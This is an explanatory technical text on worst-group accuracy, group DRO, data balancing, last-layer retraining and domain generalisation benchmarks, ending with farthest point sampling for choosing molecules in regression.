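In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest, then trained with ERM. This keeps only 224 pictures in Waterbirds, 5,548 in CelebA and 9,126 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, or between 3% and 5% of each dataset. They also tried keeping all the data but sampling every group equally often. In a fourth dataset, CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or harmless, and groups are defined by the identities mentioned. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

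| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Sampling groups equally often | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO clearly outperformed balancing only on MultiNLI. Negations occur in just 7% of those sentence pairs, so a network has to learn much else to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation because it discards most of the data the network needs for the rest of the task.

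ERM also did far better in these experiments than in the earlier ones, with 79.7% accuracy in the worst CelebA group compared with 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Much of the benefit of group labels therefore comes from using them to choose settings, which doesn't require changing the training objective.

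With only weak regularisation, group DRO lost 10.3 points and equal sampling lost 12, but discarding data lost only 1.5. This fits the theory of Zhai and colleagues, because discarding data changes the set of examples that the network must fit. Discarding data was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested it on the same kinds of bird against the original backgrounds and against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. For a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, so the networks trained on the original images had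 learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They performed badly on the original backgrounds because their last layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and fitted only a new last layer, using a small validation set with groups of equal size. They compared the result with published figures for group DRO. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

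| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Differences of about a point between the two methods mean little. On CelebA, for example, the standard error of group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 2.3 points. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points and group DRO lowered it by 1.4 to 4.6, so the simpler method takes less compute but does not consistently preserve more average accuracy. The comparison also slightly favours last-layer retraining, because it trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

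On these image datasets, worst-group training seems mainly to change how a network uses its features, with much less effect on which features it has. This is not true everywhere. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly throughout training, the network didn't learn to recognise the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to correct its predictions. Another test aimed to make a network classify objects by shape instead of texture. Training a new last layer on altered pictures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%. Group DRO's three-point lead on MultiNLI may also mean that the earlier layers matter there.

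ResNet-50 and BERT are small compared with the models in use in 2026, so the gains may differ in size on current models. However, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the background experiments with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection and got similar results. Better pretraining could reduce the problem before anyone applies a worst-group method, because in Zhai and colleagues' theory the starting point is one of the few things that affect the outcome.

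### Why discarding data can lower worst-group error

For models that fit their training data perfectly, a standard generalisation bound limits the error of the worst such model. With fewer examples, more models fit, so the bound can only rise. Choosing a training set to minimise the bound would therefore mean keeping all the data. Yet discarding data lowered worst-group error in these experiments, even though it raised the bound.

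Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) explain the effect in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* by studying the maximum-margin classifier. In one dimension, its boundary lies halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. The more examples a class has, the further its most extreme example tends to lie from its centre, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller class.

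Suppose a majority class of 10,000 examples follows a normal distribution centred at −4 and a minority class of 100 follows one centred at 4, both with standard deviation 1. On average, the majority example nearest the minority class lies about 3.85 from the majority centre, at −0.15, and the minority example nearest the majority class lies about 2.51 from the minority centre, at 1.49. The boundary is halfway between these two examples, at about 0.67. If we discard majority examples until 100 remain, the boundary moves to about 0, midway between the two centres.

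| Errors per million new cases | All data, boundary at 0.67 | Balanced data, boundary at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority class | 434 | 32 |
| Majority class | 1.5 | 32 |
| Average, at training shares | 6 | 32 |

Balancing cuts the minority's error by more than 90% but makes the average error about five times as high. ERM's boundary is off-centre in the majority's favour, so anyone who expects the training proportions to persist is better off keeping all the data. These figures don't account for random variation in where the extreme examples fall.

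The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class were spread evenly over an interval, adding examples could not push its most extreme one past the end of the interval, so balancing would not help. When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it, and the classifier comes to depend on the spurious attribute.

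Chaudhuri and colleagues proved these results for linear classifiers and then checked them on features from ResNet-50. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The gain was almost the same when they reduced the features to the four directions with the most variation. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% and average accuracy from 89% to 93%. The average probably rose because waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are much more common in the test set than in the training set. The average fell when the groups were weighted by their shares of the training set, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

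The features of the four groups had long tails on both datasets, as the explanation requires. Tails therefore plausibly contribute to the success of balancing, but other causes may too.

### Mislabelled and unusual examples

Training that concentrates on a small group also makes that group's labels more important. In a group of 56 pictures, a single wrong label carries almost 2% of the weight in the group's average loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that three species in Waterbirds are labelled "waterbird" although they are landbirds. Correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, which is more than the difference between many competing methods.

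The danger is greater for methods that work without group labels, such as minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, because outliers can make up much of that fraction.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. On 5,049 training records, two worst-case methods of this kind had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the worst-case methods performed well and were stable. Flipping 20% of the labels brought both problems back but affected ERM only slightly. The removal procedure may also have discarded correct records that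 were hard to predict, so the label-flipping test is clearer evidence that outliers cause the problems.

Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the highest losses in every batch and apply the worst-case method to the rest. In the earlier example of ten cases, the average over the worst fifth was 0.7. If we drop the highest loss, 0.9, the average over the worst fifth of the remaining nine is 0.32. Dropping that case helps if it was a typing error, but if it was the only patient with a rare disease, the method ignores the person it should protect. We can't tell which it was from the loss alone. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

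Differentially private training can undo worst-group weighting because it limits the influence of each example. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Suppose the limit is 1, and an example from a small group has a gradient of length 0.5 and a weight of 20. Its weighted gradient has length 10 and is cut to 1, so the example gets twice its original influence instead of twenty times.

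The method in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) avoids this by drawing more examples from groups with high losses instead of multiplying their gradients. It adjusts each group's limit on gradient length to keep the privacy guarantee constant. The paper reports substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. Privacy still limits how much a very small group can contribute to each training step.

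### When the minority group itself shifts

Group DRO guards against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the training examples within each group are representative. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption with a version of CelebA in which the blond men, the smallest group, wear no glasses in the training set but all wear them in the test set. The strongest existing method on the original data was PDE, which starts training on groups of equal size and adds more data in stages. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 34.7 percentage points on the modified data.

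| Method | Worst group, original | Worst group, shifted | Average, original | Average, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| New last layer, fitted on training data | 80.7 | 50.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 91.3 |

Average accuracy hardly changed for the existing methods because blond men make up so little of the data. A developer who monitored only the average, or who measured worst-group accuracy on men without glasses, would have missed the failure.

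Jo and colleagues' method allows for such changes by altering the examples during training. It moves the features that the network computes just before its last layer a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, then weights the groups as group DRO does. The permitted distance for a group of $n_g$ examples is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so an example from a group of 56 can move almost eight times as far as one from a group of 3,498. The objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss they want to control, because it may include combinations of features that no real picture produces. They argue that the bound is nearly tight in practice but don't prove it. Konti and colleagues pursue the same aim by altering the inputs, and tested their method on financial data.

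On the shifted CelebA data, minimising this bound raised worst-group accuracy by 12.3 points over group DRO and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 91.7% with group DRO and 93.7% with the new method, and average accuracy was almost equal. On coloured digits, Jo and colleagues rotated the images in the smallest group by 90 degrees in the test set only. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9% with group DRO and from 73.6% to 71.8% with the new method.

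Jo and colleagues designed these shifts together with the method, so independent tests on natural shifts would be more convincing. Moving features around also can't fully replace missing examples. On CelebA, their method's worst-group accuracy was still 18 points lower when the blond men wore glasses.

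## Whether the training domains resemble the unseen one

In Jo and colleagues' test, the blond men wore glasses, unlike those in training, but the photographs were otherwise familiar. Domain generalisation is harder because the whole test domain is new. A model trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then work on another, such as sketches. A limit on the largest training-domain error also limits the error on any mixture of those domains, so what it implies for the new domain depends on how close that domain is to one of these mixtures.

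For losses between 0 and 1, we can make this precise with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a new domain $Q$ lies at distance $\tau$ from the nearest mixture, then

$$R_Q(f)\le R_{\max}(f)+\tau.$$

If the worst training-domain error $R_{\max}$ is 0.10 and $\tau=0.05$, the error on the new domain is at most 0.15. Photographs and sketches have almost no images in common, so for them $\tau$ is near 1 and the bound is uninformative. Since $\tau$ is the same for every model, minimising the bound means minimising $R_{\max}$, as group DRO does, however much the new domain differs from the training domains.

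### Interpolation and extrapolation

In the coloured-digits example mentioned earlier, colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain, whereas shape matches it in 75% of cases in all three. The test domain is therefore 0.70 from the nearest mixture of training domains. The bound is $0.20+0.70=0.90$ for the colour model and $0.25+0.70=0.95$ for the shape model, while their true errors are 0.90 and 0.25. The bound is exact for the colour model but 0.70 too high for the shape model, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

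*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) calls a new domain an interpolation if it is a mixture of the training domains. Its definition of extrapolation, which follows an earlier proposal, allows mixture weights as low as $-\alpha$ as long as they still add up to 1. The coloured test domain is an extrapolation in this sense, with a weight of −7 on the 90% domain and 8 on the 80% domain, because $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$.

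| Weight of 90% domain | Weight of 80% domain | Colour matches label | Error of colour model | Error of shape model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 8 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

For two training domains with errors $R_1\ge R_2$, the largest error over all such extrapolations is

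$$R_1+\alpha\,(R_1-R_2).$$

Minimising the worst-case bound penalises unequal errors across the training domains. The bound is $0.20+0.10\alpha$ for the colour model and 0.25 for the shape model, so the minimax choice switches to the shape model once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. But a developer can't learn from the two training domains whether $\alpha$ should be 0 or 7.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Its seven image datasets include the coloured digits, photographs from camera traps, and PACS, which consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each test, they held out one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, trying 20 random settings per method and test domain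 and repeating the whole study three times.

With settings chosen on held-out examples from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and group DRO 65.5%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that should be used in the same way in every domain, averaged 66.0%. CORAL, which makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains, had the highest average at 67.2%, negligibly above ERM. Most of group DRO's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, group DRO averaged 70.9% and ERM 71.3%. These scores are averages over the hidden domains, so they measure expected error on a new domain and might not reflect an improvement in the worst one.

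In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and chose settings on separate validation domains. The table shows six of the datasets, each with its own measure, where higher is better.

| Dataset | What changes | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | New cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
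| RxRx1 | New batches of cell images | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules with new scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | Worst demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments, the one dataset of the ten in which every test group also occurs in training. IRM's gain there came from sampling the minority groups more often, not from its penalty. On the other nine datasets group DRO scored lower than ERM, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of more than six points on Camelyon17.

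Data from the new domains helped much more than any training objective. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training examples with examples from the test domains, ERM's score rose from 32.3 to 48.6 on FMoW and from 29.9 to 39.8 on RxRx1, so the low scores weren't due to those domains being inherently harder. But in records of police stops, which they left out of the benchmark, training on the racial groups and locations with the worst predictions didn't improve those predictions, probably because the data there were noisier. Minimising the largest loss would have put weight on noise in that case.

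Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) separated two kinds of shift in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*. In a diversity shift, the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, a misleading feature such as colour changes its relation to the label. On four datasets with mainly diversity shift, average accuracy was 70.5% for ERM and 68.9% for group DRO, and nearly all of the difference came from the camera-trap photographs. On three datasets with mainly correlation shift, the averages were 63.1% for ERM, 63.7% for group DRO and 73.0% for IRM. IRM's lead came from the coloured digits, where it scored 60.2% against ERM's 29.9% with settings chosen on the test domain. On the other two datasets, it averaged 0.3 points below ERM. Huang and colleagues also object that DomainBed's settings included batches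 of only eight examples, which leaves worst-case methods few hard examples to choose from.

All these networks are small by the standards of 2026. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results for linear classifiers on features from larger pretrained models. With features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, plain ERM averaged 95.0% on PACS and 87.0% on the hardest of the four styles, compared with 85.7% and 78.0% for the ERM networks in DomainBed. CLIP's training images came from the web and probably included plenty of sketches and cartoons, so CLIP had probably been trained on images in the hidden style even though the classifier hadn't. Giving the classifier a short description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch", usually raised accuracy further, but hardly at all for the largest models. The comparison didn't include group DRO or IRM, so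 it doesn't show whether either would improve accuracy with such features. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites DomainBed's result for ERM as the reason for its own tests.

### When new domains keep arriving

Rosenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for ERM's strength. They study a game in which, each round, a developer picks a model, an adversary picks a mixture of the known domains as the next test domain, and the developer sees that domain and may retrain. They measure the developer's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. For losses with a minimum amount of upward curvature, such as squared loss in simple models, they prove that no method can keep this difference below the order of $\log T$ after $T$ rounds. ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves that rate.

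Minimax training can do much worse in this game because it does not depend on how often each domain appears. In the example with domains A and B, suppose the developer has seen each domain once and every later round is B. The minimax constant stays at 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25 per round, or 2.5 over ten rounds. ERM moves from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and its total loss over the ten rounds is 0.56.

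If the adversary may also extrapolate and can react to the developer's choices, no method can guarantee that the average excess loss per round shrinks. If the adversary must fix the sequence of domains in advance, the total excess loss grows at best as $\sqrt T$, and ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this rate. Ignoring constants, the average excess loss after 100 rounds is about 0.10, compared with 0.05 for interpolation. However, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

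These results favour ERM for a developer who faces many domains and can retrain after each. They don't help if a single failure is unacceptable, and Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that one-shot minimax suits such safety-critical uses.

### Features that only look stable

IRM was meant for the one-shot case. It splits a model into a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a classifier $\beta$ that uses them, and minimises

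$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[R_e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\beta R_e(\Phi,\beta)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $E$ is the number of training domains. The gradient is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would reduce the loss in that domain. In the coloured digits, the right degree of confidence in colour is 90% in one domain and 80% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. A classifier based on shape is, and it escapes the penalty.

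*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works, assuming unlimited data from each training domain. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d$ others have a relation that shifts between domains. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best predictor based on the fixed features when there are more than $d$ training domains. With $d$ or fewer, it relies on shifting features.

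Suppose two shifting features have equal spread, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The features average $(2y, y)$ in one training domain and $(y, 2y)$ in the other. Their sum averages $3y$ in both, so it looks like a stable feature. In a new domain with averages $(-2y, -y)$, the sum averages $-3y$ and predicts the wrong label most of the time. A third training domain with averages $(y, y)$ would have exposed the problem, since no nonzero weighted sum of the two features has the same average in all three. But photographs have far more than two features that can shift, and the DomainBed datasets have only three to six domains each.

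With nonlinear features, more domains may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that nearly matches the ideal one on the training domains and has a penalty near zero. But it behaves like ERM when the shifting features are far from their training averages, and if the correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on training data.

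### Guarding against a shift of a chosen size

*Anchor regression* (2018) describes a method that lets the developer choose how cautious to be. An anchor is an outside variable, such as the domain label, that accounts for differences within the training data. The method minimises squared error but gives a weight $\gamma$ to the part of the prediction errors that varies with the anchor. If the anchor is the domain label, this part is each domain's average signed error.

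Suppose that a model predicts the severity $Y$ of an illness from a cause $X$ and a laboratory measurement $S$, with

$$Y=X+\varepsilon,\qquad S=Y+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with variance 1 and $\delta$ is the laboratory's calibration error. The two training laboratories have $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$. The prediction $X+b(S-X)$ has an expected squared error of

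$$(1-b)^2+b^2+b^2\delta^2.$$

Anchor regression minimises $(1-b)^2+b^2+\gamma b^2$, which is the largest error over all laboratories with a calibration error of at most $\sqrt\gamma$. The solution is $b=1/(2+\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ERM, with $b=1/3$. Group DRO also gives $b=1/3$, because the two training laboratories have equal losses for every $b$, so reweighting them changes nothing. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches 0 and the prediction relies on the cause alone.

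| Calibration error in new laboratory | ERM and group DRO | Anchor regression, γ = 9 | Cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

Ignoring the measurement raises the loss by half in familiar laboratories but lowers it once the calibration error is more than twice that seen in training. Setting $\gamma=9$ is a compromise that guards against an error three times that seen in training. Group DRO can't make this trade because ignoring the measurement raises the loss in both training laboratories.

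Raising $\gamma$ further doesn't always lead to the causal predictor, even in the limit. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) contains a counterexample with two domains. Making the average errors of two domains equal is a single condition, which many predictors can satisfy if there are several features. As with IRM, a few domains may not be enough to tell stable features from shifting ones.

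### Worst cases from a causal diagram

If the data can't settle which features are stable, someone has to supply that knowledge. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) supply it with a causal diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects and marks the variables whose mechanism may change in the new domain. They then search for the causal model in which a given classifier has the largest error, among all models that reproduce the training data and are consistent with the diagram. With enough data the resulting bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound would hold under the same assumptions. The classifier with the smallest bound therefore also has the smallest worst-case error, which was not true of the bound with $\tau$.

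In one example, ten binary causes determine the label $Y$, except that noise flips it 20% of the time. A variable $W$ records the noise almost perfectly in training but is random in the new domain. Another variable $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise.

| What the classifier uses | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
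| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier based on $W$ looks best in training but could be wrong up to 90% of the time in a domain the diagram allows. The usual causal predictor is stable but needlessly conservative. Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a method for finding the classifier with the smallest bound. Here it selected the classifier based on $Z$, which has a worst-case error of 5%. In a smaller example, a classifier had errors of about 11% and 6% in two training domains, and the new domain shared one mechanism with each. The largest possible error was 18%, so the guarantee is informative even though the new domain isn't a mixture of the old ones.

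On the coloured digits, the method generated a domain in which colour almost always matched the label, then another in which the relation was reversed. Training for the worst of these domains produced a classifier that ignored colour. Its worst-case error was about 0.25, the same as for a classifier trained on grey digits. The worst-case error was 0.65 for IRM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.95 for ERM. Jalaldoust and colleagues say the comparison isn't like for like, because only their method was told that the role of colour could change, and the method's guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct.

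### Choosing among trained models

A developer usually trains many models with different settings and keeps one. That choice can cancel the benefit of the training objective. In the coloured-digit task, the colour model is 85% accurate and the shape model 75% accurate on validation examples drawn equally from the two training domains. A developer who selects by this accuracy will discard the shape model even if IRM has found it.

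Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of selecting the settings. The figures are average accuracies over all seven datasets.

| Data used to select the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| A held-out training domain | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

ERM's score varied by 5.1 points with the selection rule, while the nine training methods differed by only 1.7 points when models were selected on the training domains. For IRM on the coloured digits, selecting on the test domain instead of the training domains raised accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard selection on the test domain as a fair benchmark, because it requires labels the developer isn't supposed to have. But the results from it show that the candidates included better models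 than the ones selected by the other rules.

Holding out a whole training domain for validation imitates the arrival of a new domain, and it is sensible with dozens of domains but risky with two or three. In DomainBed it did worse than using held-out examples from the training domains, mainly because ERM's accuracy on the coloured digits fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. That dataset has only two training domains for each test, so holding one out leaves a single domain to train on. Koh and colleagues found that separate validation domains worked as well as or better than familiar ones, and they suggest that the larger number of domains in WILDS may explain the disagreement. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) also reports better results with held-out domains when tuning linear classifiers on fixed features, for example 45.4% against 38.8% on camera-trap photographs.

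### Which objective suits which shift

If only the proportions of known groups can change, group DRO addresses the right problem, and results on CivilComments support using it. If new domains come from the same population as many training domains, as new cameras or hospitals often do, ERM is the better default, and extra effort is better spent on pretrained features and data from more domains. When a feature's relation to the label may weaken or reverse beyond anything seen in training, neither method is safe. A more conservative predictor can then be worth using despite its higher error in familiar domains, provided the developer knows which relation is likely to change.

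A few labelled examples from the new domain can replace much of this guesswork. Of ten coloured digits from the test domain, the colour model would classify about one correctly and the shape model seven or eight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them. If labels are too expensive, a developer may be able to adapt the model with unlabelled examples.

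## Choosing training points by coverage in regression

Chemists often have to choose which few molecules in a pool to label, because computing one property of one molecule from quantum mechanics can be slow, while listing candidate molecules takes almost no time. They label a small part of the pool and train a regression model (one that predicts a number) to estimate the property for the rest.

One option is active learning, in which the chemist labels some molecules, trains a model, labels the ones it is least certain about, and repeats. The resulting training set suits that model and that property. Climaco and Garcke instead study rules that use only the features, so that the same labelled molecules can serve several models and possibly several properties. Such rules can measure little besides how well the chosen points cover the pool.

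### Farthest point sampling

The fill distance introduced earlier measures this coverage. For a pool $\mathcal D$ and a selected set $\mathcal L$ it is

$$h=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}\;\min_{x_j\in\mathcal L}\|x-x_j\|,$$

so every point in the pool has a selected point within distance $h$. Finding the $b$ points with the smallest fill distance is NP-hard. Farthest point sampling (FPS) is a quick approximation. It starts from a random point and keeps adding the pool point that is farthest from its nearest selected point.

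If six points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 and selection starts at 0, the next point selected is 12, the farthest from 0. The point at 7 is then 5 away from its nearest selected point and the others are at most 3 away from theirs, so 7 comes next, followed by 3.

| Points selected | Fill distance | Smallest possible with as many points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 |
| 0, 12 | 5 | 4 |
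| 0, 12, 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 12, 7, 3 | 1 | 1 |

FPS gives a fill distance at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose FPS has selected $b$ points and the farthest remaining point is at distance $h$. These $b+1$ points are all at least $h$ apart, because each was at least that far from the earlier ones when FPS added it. For any set of $b$ points, two of the $b+1$ points must share a nearest member of that set, and since they are at least $h$ apart, one of them is at least $h/2$ away from it. So no set of $b$ points has a fill distance below $h/2$. Guaranteeing a factor smaller than 2 is NP-hard. FPS is also fast. Climaco and Garcke used it to select 1,000 points from about 3.3 million, each with 256 features, in roughly 70 seconds.

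### From fill distance to the largest error

The link between coverage and error is a bound on the largest expected error over the unlabelled points. Let $m(x)$ be the model's prediction, $\mu(x)$ the average label of cases with features $x$, and $x_j$ the labelled point nearest to $x$. For absolute error, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathbb E|m(x)-Y|\le |m(x)-m(x_j)|+|m(x_j)-\mu(x_j)|+|\mu(x_j)-\mu(x)|+\mathbb E|\mu(x)-Y|.$$

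Suppose the model's prediction changes by at most $\lambda_m$ per unit of distance and the average label by at most $\lambda_y$. These limits on steepness are called Lipschitz constants. The first and third terms on the right are then at most $\lambda_m h$ and $\lambda_y h$. The second is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal L}$, the largest expected error on any labelled point. The last is the noise in the label, which we assume to be at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Since this holds for every unlabelled $x$,

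$$\max_{x}\,\mathbb E|m(x)-Y|\le h(\lambda_m+\lambda_y)+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\mathcal L}.$$

If both constants are 2, the noise level is 0.1, the training error is 0.05 and the fill distance is 0.3, the bound is 1.35. Halving the fill distance lowers the bound to 0.75, but better coverage alone cannot lower it below 0.15.

Assuming a finite $\lambda_y$ excludes properties that jump when a molecule barely changes, or features that place very different molecules close together. Assuming a finite $\lambda_m$ excludes models whose predictions change in steps, such as decision trees, but allows the common kernel methods and neural networks. The uniform limit on noise excludes pools where some measurements are far less reliable than others, unless one accepts a bound set by the least reliable ones.

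The bound also depends on $\lambda_m$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal L}$, which are properties of the trained model and so change with the points selected. FPS reduces $h$ but does not control the other two. If widely scattered points are harder to fit, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal L}$ can rise while $h$ falls, and the bound may not improve.

Climaco and Garcke computed the whole bound in a small example, where a linear model predicted the product of two coordinates after training on 10, 30 or 50 of 1,000 points in a square. Both the bound and the largest error were lower with FPS than with random selection, with and without noise. However, the largest error under FPS soon stopped falling, and the bound did not always reflect this. The error probably stopped falling because a linear model can't fit this surface. The product is 1 at two opposite corners of the square and −1 at the other two, so every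 linear function is off by at least 1 at one of the corners, however well the training points cover the square.

### Tests on molecules

The main experiments used three standard collections of small organic molecules. For the 7,165 molecules in QM7, the task was to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. For the 21,786 in QM8, it was to predict the energy of the lowest electronic transition. For 130,202 in QM9, it was to predict the gap between two electron energy levels, which is related to stability. Climaco and Garcke labelled between 1% and 10% of each collection and measured errors on the rest. They trained a three-layer neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. They averaged the results over five runs for each selection rule and training set size.

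The experiments compared FPS with random sampling and two rules designed to reduce typical distances rather than the largest one. Facility location greedily adds points to reduce the sum of distances from each pool point to its nearest selected point. K-medoids++ divides the pool into clusters and selects a central point from each.

FPS gave the lowest largest error on all three collections and with both models. Its advantage was biggest at small budgets, where its largest error had already levelled off while the largest errors under the other rules were still high and falling slowly. The fill distances showed the same pattern, so in these tests the quantity in the bound tracked the error it bounds. Breustedt, Climaco and colleagues likewise found that choosing diverse training molecules from QM9 improved the robustness of kernel methods and of graph neural networks, which represent a molecule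 as atoms joined by bonds.

However, FPS did not clearly reduce the mean error compared with the other rules, and with the neural network at a 5% budget it had a higher mean error than one of them on every collection. Climaco and Garcke contrast this with classification, where an earlier bound connects the fill distance to average error.

For kernel regression, the training error was about the same under FPS and random sampling. For the neural network on QM8 and QM9, it was higher under FPS, as feared, and the largest error on the training molecules exceeded the largest error on the unlabelled ones. The largest error on unlabelled molecules was still lower under FPS than under the other rules, so following the bound was the right choice here even though its training-error term was higher.

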